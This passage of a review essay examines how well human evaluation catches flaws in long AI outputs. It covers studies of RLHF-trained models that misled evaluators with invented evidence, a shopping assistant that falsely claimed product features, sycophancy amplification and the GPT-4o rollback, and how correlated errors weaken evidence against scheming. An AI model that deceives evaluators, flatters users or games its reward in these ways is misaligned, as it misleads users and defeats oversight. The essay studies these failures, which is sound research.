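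Experts seem to give accuracy more weight than non-experts do. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with degrees in seven fields to compare answers to questions in their own field and explain each choice in a paragraph. The researchers analysed 50 of these paragraphs, and 36 mentioned factual accuracy, compared with 20 of 50 comments by non-experts in an earlier study. Experts treated completeness as decisive 12 times and non-experts 6 times. Non-experts more often cited conciseness and specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject. Both groups treated ease of understanding as decisive equally often, and more often than any other factor.

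The two groups compared different answers to different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. Both groups also gave their reasons after choosing, and Wu's results make such reasons harder to trust. Still, an expert can notice what both answers leave out. One expert preferred an explanation of baldness that gave two causes over one that gave a single cause, then pointed out that neither mentioned genetics. Participants in the studies of omission neglect usually missed gaps like this.

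Recent work on research reports still collects overall preferences. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three people, each with a master's degree or higher, compared each pair of reports, and the majority choice was used as training data. The paper lists usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the request as examples of what they were to consider, but not accuracy or sourcing.

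Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, collected expert rankings of research reports and separate expert judgments of relevance, coverage and citations. They conclude that overall rankings are useful for comparing whole systems, but that evaluating a particular property requires asking about it directly.

### Length and formatting

Length is one of the easiest properties to see, and reward models pick it up. Wu's smaller reward model gave somewhat higher scores to longer replies even with the original labels, with a correlation of 0.16. This rose to 0.29 when 30 per cent of labels were swapped. (The paper also reports 0.39 with half the labels swapped, but that is a different kind of correlation. The like-for-like figure is 0.15.)

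Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, and its operators rank models by the results. Because users may favour answers for being long or heavily formatted, the operators also offer a ranking that adjusts for style. In simplified form, it adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A's answer wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + c × difference in length + similar terms for headings, lists and bold text).

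Fitting the formula to users' choices gives a value for c and a strength for each model. The strengths estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

The adjustment for length doesn't distinguish between longer answers that won because they looked thorough and those that won because they were thorough. If longer answers tend to cover more, the adjustment attributes part of the effect of coverage to length, and a model that writes full answers gets a lower score than its coverage warrants. The adjustment also can't correct for properties that users didn't see.

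### How often evaluators agree

Judging long outputs takes time. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), people reported spending about two minutes on each pair of paragraph-long answers, and said they often didn't know enough about the topic to judge correctness. Experts took 15 to 30 minutes per pair in a study by Xu and colleagues, and 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports in one by Hwang and colleagues.

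More time and expertise have not produced close agreement. Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. If each answer wins about half the time, two experts made the same choice between 70 and 83 per cent of the time. Hwang and colleagues report 55 per cent agreement on rankings. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which used reports that combine text and images, experts agreed 70 per cent of the time.

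We can't conclude from these figures that agreement falls as outputs get longer. Hwang and colleagues allowed ties, which makes exact agreement less likely, and told the experts to follow their own preferences. Their paper lists other studies of long reports, which found agreement of 68 to 84 per cent. Agreement also depends on how different the outputs are. Two evaluators will usually agree about a good report and a terrible one, but may disagree about two good ones that suit different readers.

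Low agreement on single pairs matters much more to the hospital, which has one pair of reports and one evaluator, than to a developer ranking whole systems. For the developer, differences between evaluators partly cancel out over many reports.

### Judging part of a long summary

Evaluators can save time by judging only a sample of an output's parts. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this on 120 summaries, each about 200 words long, of short stories and biomedical articles. They split the summaries into short units, usually clauses, and had three people judge whether the source supported each unit. A summary's score was the share of its units that the source supported.

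Evaluators agreed more closely when they judged summaries unit by unit than when they rated whole summaries. The typical spread between their scores fell from 14.0 to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale.

The researchers then recalculated the scores from a random half of each person's judgments. The correlation with the full scores, measured by Kendall's tau, was between 0.78 and 0.89, so, ignoring ties, the half-scores put 89 to 95 per cent of pairs of summaries in the same order as the full scores. The spread between evaluators rose by 30 to 40 per cent. Giving each person a different random half worked better than giving everyone the same half, as with the pooled random checks in the earlier calculations.

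This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The half-scores come from the same judgments as the full scores, so the two were bound to be similar. The summaries also contained many errors, and Krishna and colleagues warn that a sample may miss errors when there are only a few.

Sampling also saves less work than it seems to. Most of the evaluators said they had to read the whole source, which ran to several thousand words, before they could judge any of the units reliably. For the hospital's reports, that would mean reading 300 references. Highlighting the most relevant source sentences sped up the first few units but otherwise didn't help much. People spotted planted errors with 92 per cent accuracy with highlights and 93 per cent without them.

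Hwang and colleagues had experts check only part of much longer texts. The experts picked five to eight central claims from each research report and checked whether the cited works supported them. This focuses the checking on claims where an error would do the most harm. Unlike a random sample, these claims can't be used to estimate how often the rest of the report is wrong, because central claims may get more care than minor ones.

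### Disagreement over research proposals

A proposal for research that nobody has done yet is even harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test built for Anthropic, measures how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals by comparing their judgments with experienced researchers' preferences. An AI model wrote the proposals. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

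To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared a researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. It rose as they became more selective:

| Preferences included | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, where the researcher reported strong confidence | 68% |
| As above, with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale (the final benchmark) | 77% |

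The final benchmark has 92 pairs, some of which compare proposals that answer different questions. Its 77 per cent figure applies only to pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a large difference. For proposals in general, the 53 per cent figure from before discussion and filtering is a better guide. The rise to 68 per cent came from both discussion and keeping only confident judgments.

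The 77 per cent is also an estimate, because often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues instead drew a score for each proposal at random from the other discussion pair and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent. The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the benchmark's preferences 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

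Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Discussion can clear up a misreading in minutes, but it may not settle whether a technique will work, since the evidence doesn't exist until someone tries it. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' opinions, which may differ from how the projects would turn out.

Another 2026 study, *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, found even less consensus when the proposals were close in quality. Its judges compared AI-written proposals with ones derived from human papers, without being told which was which. Each kind won about half the time, and the judges were unanimous on only 7 to 12 per cent of comparisons. When they compared the same AI system's proposals with those of a weaker method, they were unanimous on 27 to 32 per cent.

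### Code review under pressure

Companies already depend on people to check large amounts of AI output. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before someone merges it into the program. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can *revert* (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI, and the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own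 measure, rose 2.3-fold.

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as a result:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
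| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval without a comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Together, the figures for volume and coverage suggest that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold, though people reviewed more code in total than before.

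The merge rate fell by six percentage points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts dipped slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the code. The researchers read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower or less visible problems.

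Flat rates can't show that review remained adequate, because both rates depend on how closely people look. Suppose reviewers reject only defective changes, and someone later reverts any defect that causes visible trouble. With invented numbers for every 100 changes:

| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes submitted | 20 | 40 |
| Caught and rejected by reviewers | 10 (half) | 10 (a quarter) |
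| Merged | 90 | 90 |
| Defective changes merged | 10 | 30 |
| Noticed later and reverted | 3 (30%) | 3 (10%) |

The merge and revert rates are identical, but the hurried team has merged three times as many defects. He and colleagues' data don't show that this happened. The AI-written changes may have been as good as the old ones, automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, and people may have read changes carefully before approving them without comment. The two rates would look the same in all of these cases.

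Two other findings make it less likely that reviewers were approving AI-written code without checking it. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They were also about as likely to get a human review, so the decline in human review seems to have affected all code at the company. But the company decided which changes to label, and it may have used AI for safer changes.

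This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, but the pattern may hold elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But He and colleagues found no such difference in rounds.

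A company could learn more by having engineers fully inspect a random sample of merged changes that no person had reviewed, along with a similar sample from before the target. If the newer changes contained more serious defects, it would know that quality had declined even though merge and revert rates stayed flat. The engineers should not know which period each change came from, since Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that a poor overall impression leads people to report more errors.

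## Training language models on judgments that miss something

The formal results predict that training on an evaluator's choices can produce outputs that look better than they are. They don't show how often this happens when developers train real language models. The best-known experiment on this found clear signs of the effect, but researchers now dispute part of its evidence.

### More approval without more correct answers

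Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers to compare people's judgments with the truth. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 tests on average).

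The researchers trained the models on three substitutes for human judgment. For reading, they used a task-specific reward model trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). The correlation between actual correctness and people's verdicts was only 0.49.

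People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the whole passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
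| Wrong judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increases of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points.

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people judged its answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the first two rows imply that people approved about 11 more wrong answers out of every 100 and rejected about 5 more right ones.

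Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier. But the model's wrong outputs had changed. Before training, it sometimes made up nonsensical evidence, or started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it kept to one answer and backed it with invented statistics or selective quotations. Its wrong programs had also become harder to read, so programmers relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

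Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models did get more answers right, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally meant to build on this work. They posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* in December 2025 and later published it in the ICLR 2026 blog track. It reports that the code for the reading task left out most of the story during training.

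The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, without the story, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 88.6 per cent in the training set and 86.4 per cent in the validation set did not. These are only a model's estimates, but GPT-4o answered 92 to 95 per cent of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

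A model in this position usually has to guess, and its reward depends on how well it argues for the guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. The trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again for the model and removed them for the reward model.

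| Training setup | Model in training sees | Reward model sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rerun | Opening of the story | No story | Falls slightly |
| New model and prompts | Full story | Full story | Rises from 49% to 72% |
| New model and prompts, text removed again | Opening of the story | No story | Stays close to chance |

Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and this no longer happened in the third setup. They write that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original training, but the text was missing in the third setup too, so this result counts against their claim. The newer model or the new prompts must have mattered, but they didn't test these separately.

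They also did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point increase. They expect the same problem with that model, since it was never given the stories either.

Wen's team replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They said that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and that shortened inputs are common in training software. They still called the deception unintended, but accepted that "intentionality is a spectrum". Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier studies the team cites had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never mentioned withholding the story. A table in the paper's appendix does omit the story from the task-specific reward model's inputs. But it also omits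 the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which was given part of it, so readers could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

The human results are still valid measurements. The evaluators could read the whole passage, and they approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the reading experiment is now much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally let a model read the text it answers questions about.

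The dispute also leaves out the case that matters most to the hospital, where the AI system has read the studies but the evaluator has not. Chandna and colleagues tested cases where the model and the judge both have the story and cases where both lack it. If only the judge lacks it, training rewards whichever answer is easier to defend. That may often be the right answer, since true claims tend to have better evidence, so accuracy could rise even though the judge can't check anything. Accuracy could also fall if invented evidence is more persuasive than real evidence.

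The third setup in the table can't show that the arguments stopped misleading people, either, and only another human study could test this. With two answers to choose from, a guessing model is right about half the time, so its accuracy has little room to fall. Its arguments could still become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed level, the pattern Wen and colleagues reported.

The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The model usually received the whole problem, and the reward came from a real but incomplete check. Because the check was the same every time, training did nothing to discourage errors that the two simplest tests didn't catch.

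### A shop assistant that knows more than its customer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a model that has evidence its evaluator lacks. An AI shopping assistant sees the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer can't see the features and sometimes can't see the prices, so she has to ask. She has one firm requirement and may also want the lowest price. Liang and colleagues score her decision as follows:

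- buying nothing scores 0
- buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1
- buying one that does scores the lowest price among suitable products, divided by the price she paid.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Television A has it and costs $1,860, and television C has it and costs $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't include the resolution. Buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 0.77. An assistant trained on customers' immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B.

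To train the assistants, Liang and colleagues had a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play a customer who visits two shops and says which service she prefers. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, 1,000 of them for validation. In one version, the simulated customer chose right after the conversations. In the other, called *hindsight simulation*, she first learned how her purchase turned out, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution.

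For one of the assistants, based on Llama 2, the average results after training were:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Satisfaction rose steadily during training on immediate feedback while utility fell, an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Customers would have been better off buying nothing. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

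### Why hindsight helps

A customer's immediate rating reflects the *foresight value*, Liang and colleagues' term for the utility she expects given her beliefs after the conversation. The assistant can raise this by making her too optimistic. The *hindsight value* is the utility predicted by a *world model*, a separate model that simulates what happens after her decision. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, the assistant's claims can still affect what she buys, but not how the purchase turns out in the simulation.

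Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the simulation needs to look. Suppose the evaluator sees the outcomes for N steps and chooses by the sigmoid formula, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Leaving out all later steps then changes the difference in scores by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and about 0.13 when N is 40. So a long enough simulation makes her choices almost the same as if she had seen the whole future. But the theorem limits only the error from stopping early, and assumes the outcomes she sees are correct.

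Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors give the assistant no reason to mislead, because those errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer. Simulating outcomes removes the reward for false claims that the simulation would expose. But the assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates. If the world model wrongly predicts that every television from one brand has 8K resolution, the assistant will learn to favor that brand. In their experiments, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 when the small model used as the assistant also simulated the outcomes.

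Feedback about a purchase also doesn't show what the other products offered. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 model, and because it met her requirement, the outcome gave her no reason to complain.

### Testing the assistants on real people

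Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online to find out whether real customers would react the same way. Each person shopped with one of two assistants based on Llama 3, rated the service, and rated it again after learning how any purchase had turned out. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the regret rate came from these choices. People who bought nothing received no further information.

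| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The study covered ten shopping scenarios and used replies generated in advance, so people could ask about a feature or a price but couldn't question the assistant freely.

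These results show that the trained assistants misled real people, but a language model made all the judgments used in training. In a separate check, 30 people compared the shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority's preference matched the language model's in all ten, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but would not be surprising even if the true rate were 75 or 80 per cent. Comparing the model with a majority also hides how much individuals disagree. People in this check seem to have chosen without seeing outcomes, so the check provides little evidence of whether the model reacts to an outcome as a person would.

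Hindsight simulation works well here because the developer already knows the hidden property. The product listing states whether a television has 8K resolution, so the simulation can reveal it. The hospital could similarly tell the evaluator, before she chooses, which references were invented. But a simulation can't reveal how the drug affects patients over eighty if nobody has the data.

### How training increases agreement with false beliefs

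Sometimes an evaluator misses an error because she believes it herself. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with a user's view even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on preferences makes models more sycophantic.

They hold the reward model fixed and treat training as changing the probability of each reply. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here β measures how strongly the developer optimises, not how closely an evaluator's choices follow her scores. When a question contains a false belief, training makes agreement more common if e^(β × reward) is larger on average for replies that agree with the belief than for replies that correct it.

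Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correcting reply. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 40 per cent, and β = 2 raises it to 65 per cent. If the model starts by agreeing 1 per cent of the time, β = 1 raises agreement to only 2.7 per cent. Mild optimisation therefore has little effect on a model that is already confident of the right answer.

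The comparisons used to train a reward model determine whether it scores agreeing replies higher. Shapira and colleagues measure bias in these comparisons with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that people choose the agreeing reply to the chance that they choose the other one. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies get a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are above zero.

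Counting how often agreeing replies win can wrongly predict whether optimisation will increase or reduce sycophancy. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60 per cent of the time in nine-tenths of the possible pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time in the rest, where the correction is especially good. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09. The reward model will therefore favour correction on average, and mild optimisation will reduce sycophancy.

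To see how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

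They then tested whether these score gaps predict how selecting high-scoring replies affects sycophancy. For each question, they generated several ordinary replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and reduced it on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

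To remedy this, they propose subtracting points when a reply agrees with a false belief, using the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false and recognise when a reply agrees with them.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

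Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asked the question also judges the replies. Someone who believes a false claim will tend to prefer replies that support it, while an independent evaluator may know better or have no opinion. They call this a conjecture and have not tested it. But independent evaluators can also share a common misconception, or prefer a reply because it sounds kinder to the user.

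ChatGPT users often rate replies to their own questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote that the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It at first attributed this behavior to placing too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

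In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead with the release.

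The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of judgment as the new reward. If users like being agreed with, a sycophantic model will do well on both. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about developers who measure progress by human approval. In Liang and colleagues' study, immediate ratings did not distinguish a misleading assistant from a more honest one.

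This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and thought each might have contributed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the ratings. A thumbs-up also records a reaction to a single reply, whereas most RLHF research concerns pairwise comparisons.

The case also doesn't show that paid evaluators would have caused the same problem. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how often this happens with paid annotation. Paid evaluators usually judge replies to someone else's question and follow written instructions. They may be in a hurry, and they have less reason than the user to care whether the answer works. A developer could compare the two groups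 by having users and independent evaluators judge the same replies to the users' questions, training a separate model on each set of judgments, and checking how often each model agrees with claims known to be false.

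## Recursive reward modelling: dividing the evaluation and assisting the evaluator

The evaluators in most of these experiments had to judge long outputs alone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving evaluators AI assistants trained by the same method as the system they help to judge. The paper presented this as a research direction whose success wasn't guaranteed.

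### How the recursion works

Suppose the hospital wants to train a system to write drug-safety reports. Its evaluator can't reliably choose between two forty-page reports, but she can judge smaller pieces of work. The training might go as follows:

1. The hospital trains a reference checker, which takes one sentence and the study it cites and labels the sentence as supported or unsupported. With the study open in front of her, the evaluator compares pairs of these verdicts in a few minutes each. The hospital then trains the checker on her choices with ordinary RLHF.
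2. The hospital trains a statistics checker, which judges whether a report has pooled comparable trials. The evaluator might not recognise a bad meta-analysis unaided, so the reference checker finds the passage in which each trial defines bleeding. With six different definitions side by side, she can tell which verdict on the pooling is better.
3. The evaluator compares whole reports. She reads for clarity herself and uses the two checkers' findings on accuracy and sourcing. Her choices train the system that writes the reports.

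Leike and colleagues compare this arrangement to a company in which managers evaluate only their own staff, with help from other teams. As the hierarchy grows, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and rely more on the assistants.

The proposal assumes that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it, as is true of many problems in computer science. For example, known methods can take exponential time to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The recursion also requires each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task of the system it helps to evaluate.

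Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that evaluating is easier than producing can fail for yes-or-no questions. Checking the answer "yes, the drug is safe" takes about as much work as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But an explanation also gives the system more opportunity to persuade the evaluator. The readers in Wen's study judged explanations, and they approved more of the wrong ones after the model was trained.

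Some questions also don't break down into easier ones. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of how to solve climate change. Evaluating an answer may raise hard economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

### What the assistants can miss

The evaluator now sees much more of each report, but still not all of it. If no assistant checks whether a report covers patients with poor kidneys, that property stays hidden from her. Leike and colleagues say the division has to be exhaustive, because training may push a neglected property in any direction. They suggest having one assistant propose a division and another point out what it leaves out. This could help with omission neglect, since the evaluator may recognise that kidney function matters once the critic mentions it.

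Other flaws appear only when someone compares the parts. Suppose two of the studies in report A followed the same patients and published results at different times. The reference checker finds that each study supports its sentence, and the statistics checker finds that both defined bleeding in the same way. The pooled figure still counts those patients twice. To find the error, someone has to compare the studies with each other, and 150 references make 11,175 pairs.

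Summaries can also hide properties, because someone who reads only a summary can't tell what it left out. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, when they trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A fixed program cut each book into short sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, judging each only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries.

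Dividing the work this way saved a lot of reading, and Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data on whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per example. To test the model's summaries, they had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write their own summaries, and rate the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, but its average score was well below that of the human summaries.

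The whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the model's summaries of individual parts, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. Training on all the levels, which might have corrected this, worked no better than training on just the first portion of each book.

Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, although the wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues also point out that growing love or resentment may show only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Similarly, a drug-safety report could mention mild dizziness in a dozen trials, and every summary could leave it out.

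The tree of summaries lets a reader trace a doubtful statement back to the original passage. This helps her find made-up statements but not omissions, since an omission leaves no statement to trace.

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Newer models can read much longer texts, so they don't have to lose context in this way. But an evaluator who doesn't read the book still depends on what the model includes in its account.

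### When small errors add up

Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate or whether the process could correct them. Suppose a verdict on a report depends on 64 smaller judgments, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. On average, about three of them will be wrong, and the chance that all 64 are right is 0.95^64, or 3.8 per cent.

Voting helps a great deal if the judges make mistakes independently. A majority of three is right with probability

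0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3 per cent,

so the chance that all 64 majorities are right rises to 63 per cent.

The vote is much less useful if the judges share blind spots. Three copies of an assistant that doesn't know about a retracted trial will all accept it, and the vote will be unanimous. The table keeps each judge at 95 per cent but varies how many of the errors all the judges make together:

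| Share of each judge's errors that all judges make | All 64 right, majority of three | All 64 right, unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% |
| Half | 17% | 20% |
| All | 3.8% | 3.8% |

If half of the errors are shared, adding judges beyond the first three hardly helps. Finding a judge who tends to make different errors works better.

How much the 3.8 per cent matters depends on how the hospital combines the judgments. If it accepts a report only when all 64 checks pass, it will reject about 96 per cent of sound reports. If it compares two reports by counting bad references, most errors won't change the result. Suppose the assistants check 32 references in each report, and A has 8 bad ones while B has 2. With the same 95 per cent reliability, B will have the lower count more than 99 per cent of the time. Errors matter more when the reports are close in quality, or when the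 choice depends on a single reference.

### Correlated errors between assistants

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that shared errors are a serious problem for plans to automate research on AI alignment. AI agents may share weights, training data and a reward model, so they may also share the reward model's biases. The people who review their work also have biases in common, and different studies often rely on the same assumptions and methods.

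An assessment can therefore be badly wrong even when no single study is. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each offer evidence that a new system is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the developer initially thinks scheming is 50 per cent likely. Each study always gives a reassuring result if the system isn't scheming, and does so half the time if it is. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent.

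Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and if it is false, the studies will be reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. The same ten results then leave the probability of scheming at about 9 per cent.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including recursive reward modelling, have no good way of combining evidence like this. The developer may not know which assumptions the studies share, and studies can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent selects them, the developer has to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents to produce a small set of new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research and that people could check. They offer an argument but no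 experiments to show how large the problem is.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on shared errors. It compared people with two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a group of people. If two assistants were each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, one would be wrong in 62 per cent of the cases where the other was wrong, compared with 5 per cent if their errors were independent.

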